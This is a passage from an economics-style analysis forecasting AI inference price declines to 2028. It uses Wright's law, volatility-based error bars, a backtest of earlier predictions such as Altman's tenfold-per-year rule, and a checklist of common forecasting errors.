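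Wright's law still gives a useful scenario. Suppose prices fell 13-fold a year while cumulative output grew tenfold a year, and output growth then slows to fourfold a year. Wright's law predicts that prices will fall 22-fold over the next two years, while the time trend predicts 169-fold. If experience and time each explain half of the past decline, as they roughly did in American wartime production, the predicted fall is about 61-fold.

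Slower growth would reduce these figures further. Amir (2026), in *Future generations of AI systems will continue to accelerate*, reports a forecast that world output will rise from 5 billion tokens a second to 317 billion by 2030, which is 2.8-fold growth a year over four years. If cumulative output also grew 2.8-fold a year, prices would fall only about tenfold by December 2028 at the same learning rate.

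### Why tokens are a doubtful measure of experience

The forecast in Amir's article also shows how inconsistent token counts are. Its figure of five billion tokens a second for the whole world equals 432 trillion a day, but TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) puts China alone above 500 trillion a day in June 2026. Either at least one figure is wrong or the two count different things.

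The second explanation is likely. Huxiu's *Token正在成为AI经济学的新尺度，但我们还不会统计它* ("Tokens are becoming the new yardstick of AI economics, but we don't yet know how to count them", 2026) reports that Google's products together processed about 107 trillion tokens a day in May, almost four times the 28 trillion or so that its API handled. China's count rose from 140 trillion to 500 trillion in one quarter, after growing by only 40 per cent in the quarter before. A broader definition could account for part of that jump, and a forecaster who applied Wright's law to these counts would mistake the change in definition for added production experience.

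Tokens also differ greatly in value. According to Huxiu, ByteDance's Doubao models process about 180 trillion tokens a day, and its model business earns about $4 billion a year. OpenAI's API handled about 22 trillion tokens a day in April, and the company's annualised revenue passed $40 billion by the end of July. These figures imply that OpenAI earns about 80 times as much per token. Much of that gap must come from differences in what the figures cover, because OpenAI's revenue includes ChatGPT subscriptions but its token count covers only the API.

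A deeper problem with treating tokens as practice is that the count can grow without anyone learning much. Aircraft workers practiced their job with each wing they built, but an AI agent that rereads the same conversation at every step adds millions of tokens to the count, most of them cached. The Decoder argues that Google's token total mostly reflects computing effort rather than real usage. Many of the savings also come from research that a company can do before it serves any customers.

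Spending on computing may be a better measure of effort, since it includes research. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that this spending grows threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Fourfold growth implies a learning rate of 72 per cent for the average fixed score, higher than for almost any technology on record. That seems too high to come from experience alone, which suggests that falling markups, outside progress or flaws in the benchmarks also contribute to the price trend.

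Time is therefore the safer predictor for a central forecast. Wright's law is more useful as a warning that prices may fall more slowly if output growth slows.

### Error bars for the average score

The average cost of reaching a fixed score fell by 47 per cent a quarter, a log rate of −0.635. Over eight quarters that adds up to −5.08, or a fall of about 160-fold. (The 169-fold in the first table comes from rounding the yearly rate to 13-fold.) The error formula for a random walk also needs the number of past quarters (m = 12), the horizon in quarters (τ = 8) and the quarterly volatility (K = 0.35, assumed).

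error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m) = 0.35² × (8 + 64/12) = 1.63

The standard deviation is 1.28 log units. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 per cent range of 2.5 log units either side of the forecast, or a factor of about 12. The range therefore runs from a 13-fold to a 2,000-fold fall in price. Future shocks contribute 60 per cent of the variance, and uncertainty about the trend contributes the rest.

The range depends heavily on the volatility.

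| Assumptions | 95% range, times cheaper after two years |
|---|---|
| K = 0.20, independent shocks | 38 to 670 |
| K = 0.35, independent shocks | 13 to 2,000 |
| K = 0.35, shocks correlated as in Farmer and Lafond's data | 6 to 4,400 |
| K = 0.50, independent shocks | 4.5 to 5,700 |

An assumed volatility of 0.35 a quarter equals 0.70 a year. That is more than double the average for computer hardware, but Farmer and Lafond's rule of thumb, under which faster-improving technologies are more volatile, would put it near 2. A value that high makes the forecast useless, because the range runs from a sevenfold price rise to a fall of more than 100,000-fold. The rule comes from technologies that improved at most a third as fast as AI, so applying it to AI is hard to justify. The price rise is also impossible if the series includes a model only when it is cheaper than every earlier one, because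 such a series can't rise.

The slower forecast from Wright's law has a somewhat narrower range because, in Lafond and colleagues' error formula, uncertainty about the learning rate matters less when experience grows more slowly than it did in the past. If growth slows from tenfold to fourfold, the central forecast is a 22-fold fall in price, with a 95 per cent range of about 2.5-fold to 190-fold. The true range is wider, because this calculation assumes that future output is known.

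### Allowing for the age of the ability

The random-walk formula assumes a constant trend, but the price of reaching a given score falls by 66 per cent a quarter at first and by 32 per cent a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye don't give a rate for the third or fourth year, so the table uses two assumed paths. In the first, the log rate of decline shrinks in a straight line for two years, and the price then keeps falling by 32 per cent a quarter. In the second, the log rate keeps shrinking by the same proportion every year.

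| When a model first reached the score | Times cheaper by December 2028 if slowing stops | If slowing continues |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 350 | 220 |
| December 2025 | 44 | 25 |
| December 2024 | 22 | 7 |

An ability that is new in December 2026 should get cheaper much faster than one that models have had for two years. Most companies budgeting for 2028 are paying for abilities that already work well, so the bottom row will usually suit them best. A central forecast of a 12-fold fall lies between that row's two figures. The breakdown into hardware and algorithms gives a similar answer, with the work becoming 9 times cheaper in two years from better algorithms alone and 18 times cheaper with better hardware as well.

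Moving the measured trend towards the class average, to allow for luck, also gives a slower rate than 13-fold a year. If that average is the hardware group's log rate of −0.48, and true rates within the class have a standard deviation of 0.5, then three years of AI data get a weight of 60 per cent. The adjusted rate is a fall of 5.6-fold a year, or about 32-fold over two years. This figure is for a score of average age, so the price of reaching an older score should fall by less.

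### How earlier forecasts turned out

The best-known statement about AI prices comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote in *Three Observations* (February 2025) that the cost of a given level of AI "falls about 10x every 12 months". As evidence, he cited a drop of about 150-fold in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024 (quoted by Willison).

The 150-fold figure doesn't fit GPT-4o. In Epoch AI's price table, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and GPT-4o cost $7.50 at its release in May 2024, a fivefold fall. The smaller GPT-4o mini, released that July, cost 26 cents, a 144-fold fall, so Altman probably meant that model. GPT-4o mini scored higher than GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond but lower on MMLU. The yearly fall was fourfold for GPT-4o and 40-fold for GPT-4o mini, so neither example supports the tenfold rule very well.

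The rule held up better than the evidence for it. It predicts that prices fall about 32-fold over the 18 months from January 2025 to July 2026.

| Measure | Fall over 18 months |
|---|---|
| Scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond | 725-fold |
| Average fixed score, at 13-fold a year | 47-fold |
| Fixed score two years old, at 4.7-fold a year | 10-fold |
| Lowest list price among the top quarter of models by January 2025 standards | 3.5-fold |
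| List prices at constant capability | 2.1-fold |
| List prices of unchanged models | 1.1-fold |

Altman's forecast was about a given level of AI, and it was close to the average price fall for a fixed score. The test is imperfect because that 13-fold average includes price falls from before February 2025. The GPQA example falls almost entirely after his statement, but it is a single, newly reached score. The last three rows use Zhu's data for exactly these 18 months, and they show that the rule would have predicted list prices in general badly.

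Altman went further in July 2025, saying that the industry was about to deliver "intelligence too cheap to meter" (Fortune, 2025). The phrase recalls a prediction that Lewis Strauss, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, made about electricity in 1954, before the cost of nuclear power rose. Altman gave no price or date, so nobody can score the remark properly. Read literally, it had not come true by December 2026, when AI companies still charged by the token and some customers had used up their annual budgets within months.

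More cautious forecasters have fewer errors to explain. In a 2024 article for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Appenzeller called the future rate of decline "very hard to predict", noting that computer prices had long depended on steady improvements in transistors, whereas AI prices fall for several independent reasons. In March 2025, Epoch AI doubted that the fastest declines would persist. The later average of 13-fold supports that doubt, although the prices of newly reached scores still fell much faster than that at first. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI said its outlook depended on the trends continuing.

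So few people published forecasts with numbers and dates that a backtest is more informative than checking them. Epoch AI's table lists the cheapest model that matched each of three older models on MMLU. For each score, a forecaster at the end of 2023 could have calculated the average rate of price decline since the first price and extended it for one year.

| Score to match | First price | End of 2023 | Forecast for end of 2024 | Actual |
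|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | $60 (November 2021) | $0.20 | $0.013 | $0.07 |
| GPT-3.5 | $20 (November 2022) | $0.75 | $0.036 | $0.07 |
| GPT-4 | $37.50 (March 2023) | $15.00 | $4.77 | $2.19 |

The forecast price was too low by a factor of five for GPT-3's score, the oldest, too low by a factor of two for GPT-3.5's, and too high by a factor of two for GPT-4's. Five weeks into 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cut the price of GPT-4's score to 18 cents, much further below the forecast. The pattern is consistent with Roodman and Bye's finding that older scores get cheaper more slowly.

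The sizes of the errors are also a rough check on the assumed volatility. With K at 0.35, the errors are 1.9, 0.7 and 0.7 standard deviations, about what the formula predicts. Three overlapping series from one market can't establish the volatility precisely, but nothing in them suggests that 0.35 is much too high.

### A forecast to check in 2027 and 2028

The table gives a forecast that someone can score later. It uses 80 per cent ranges, which leave a one in ten chance on each side, because a 95 per cent range would exclude almost nothing.

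| Quantity | Times cheaper by December 2027 | By December 2028 | 80% range for December 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost of scores first reached around December 2024 | 4 | 12 | 2.4 to 63 |
| List prices at constant capability | 1.7 | 2.8 | 1.1 to 6.7 |
| List prices of unchanged models | 1.07 | 1.15 | not estimated |

The first range uses the same volatility as before, which may be too high for older scores because their prices probably fluctuate less. The second range combines the statistical interval around Zhu's rate with an assumed yearly volatility of 0.4. Zhu warns against extrapolating that rate, so the second row deserves less confidence than the first.

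The median forecast for the company with the $10 batch is 83 cents, with a range from 16 cents to about $4.20. If the company needs a single figure for a budget, it should use the average of the possible prices, about $1.90, instead of the median.

The company's total costs may fall much less. A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article expected the cost of finished work to fall far more slowly, since that work also needs retries and a person to approve the result. In the earlier example of a two-hour engineering task, inference cost $14.40 out of a total of $74.40. Making inference 12 times cheaper would reduce the total to $61.20, a saving of 18 per cent.

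The forecast's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the actual price to the predicted price, divided by the standard deviation of 1.28. If the price of the work falls by a factor of four by December 2028 instead of the predicted 12, the forecast misses by 0.86 standard deviations. That would disappoint the buyer but would be no reason to reject the method. The forecaster should fix the list of benchmark scores now, because in 2028 it would be easy to pick scores that fit the forecast.

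### Checklist

These errors are common enough to look for in any forecast of AI prices.

- It uses the trend in one quantity to predict another, for example by applying the 13-fold fall in the price of a fixed score to a company's total AI bill.
- It annualises a few months of data, which is how the figure of 900-fold per year arose.
- It starts from the launch price of a record-setting model and assumes that the steep early fall will last.
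- It compares percentage falls directly instead of log rates.
- It applies Wright's law to token counts whose definition changed between years.
- It treats the end of a discount, a switch to smaller models or a higher share of cached tokens as a change in the cost of computing.
- It gives a range without stating the volatility behind it, or takes the volatility from a few smooth quarters.

Some later observations would count against the forecast made here, and others would help to explain why it had failed.

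- By December 2027, the cost of the chosen scores has fallen by less than 1.4-fold or more than 11-fold. Each has a one in ten chance if the forecast is right. A single flat quarter means little, because about one quarter in six should show no fall.
- Hosts of open models stop cutting prices while closed models keep getting cheaper. This would suggest that the remaining decline comes from shrinking markups and will end.
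- New models stop being cheaper than the older models they match. Price cuts on existing models are unlikely to make up for this.
- Chip rents rise for another year and token prices start to follow. The forecast assumes that better hardware and algorithms will outweigh any shortage of chips.
- Growth in token volume slows sharply. If prices then fall more slowly too, Wright's law becomes more credible and the forecast needs a production estimate. If they keep falling at the old rate, time is the better predictor.
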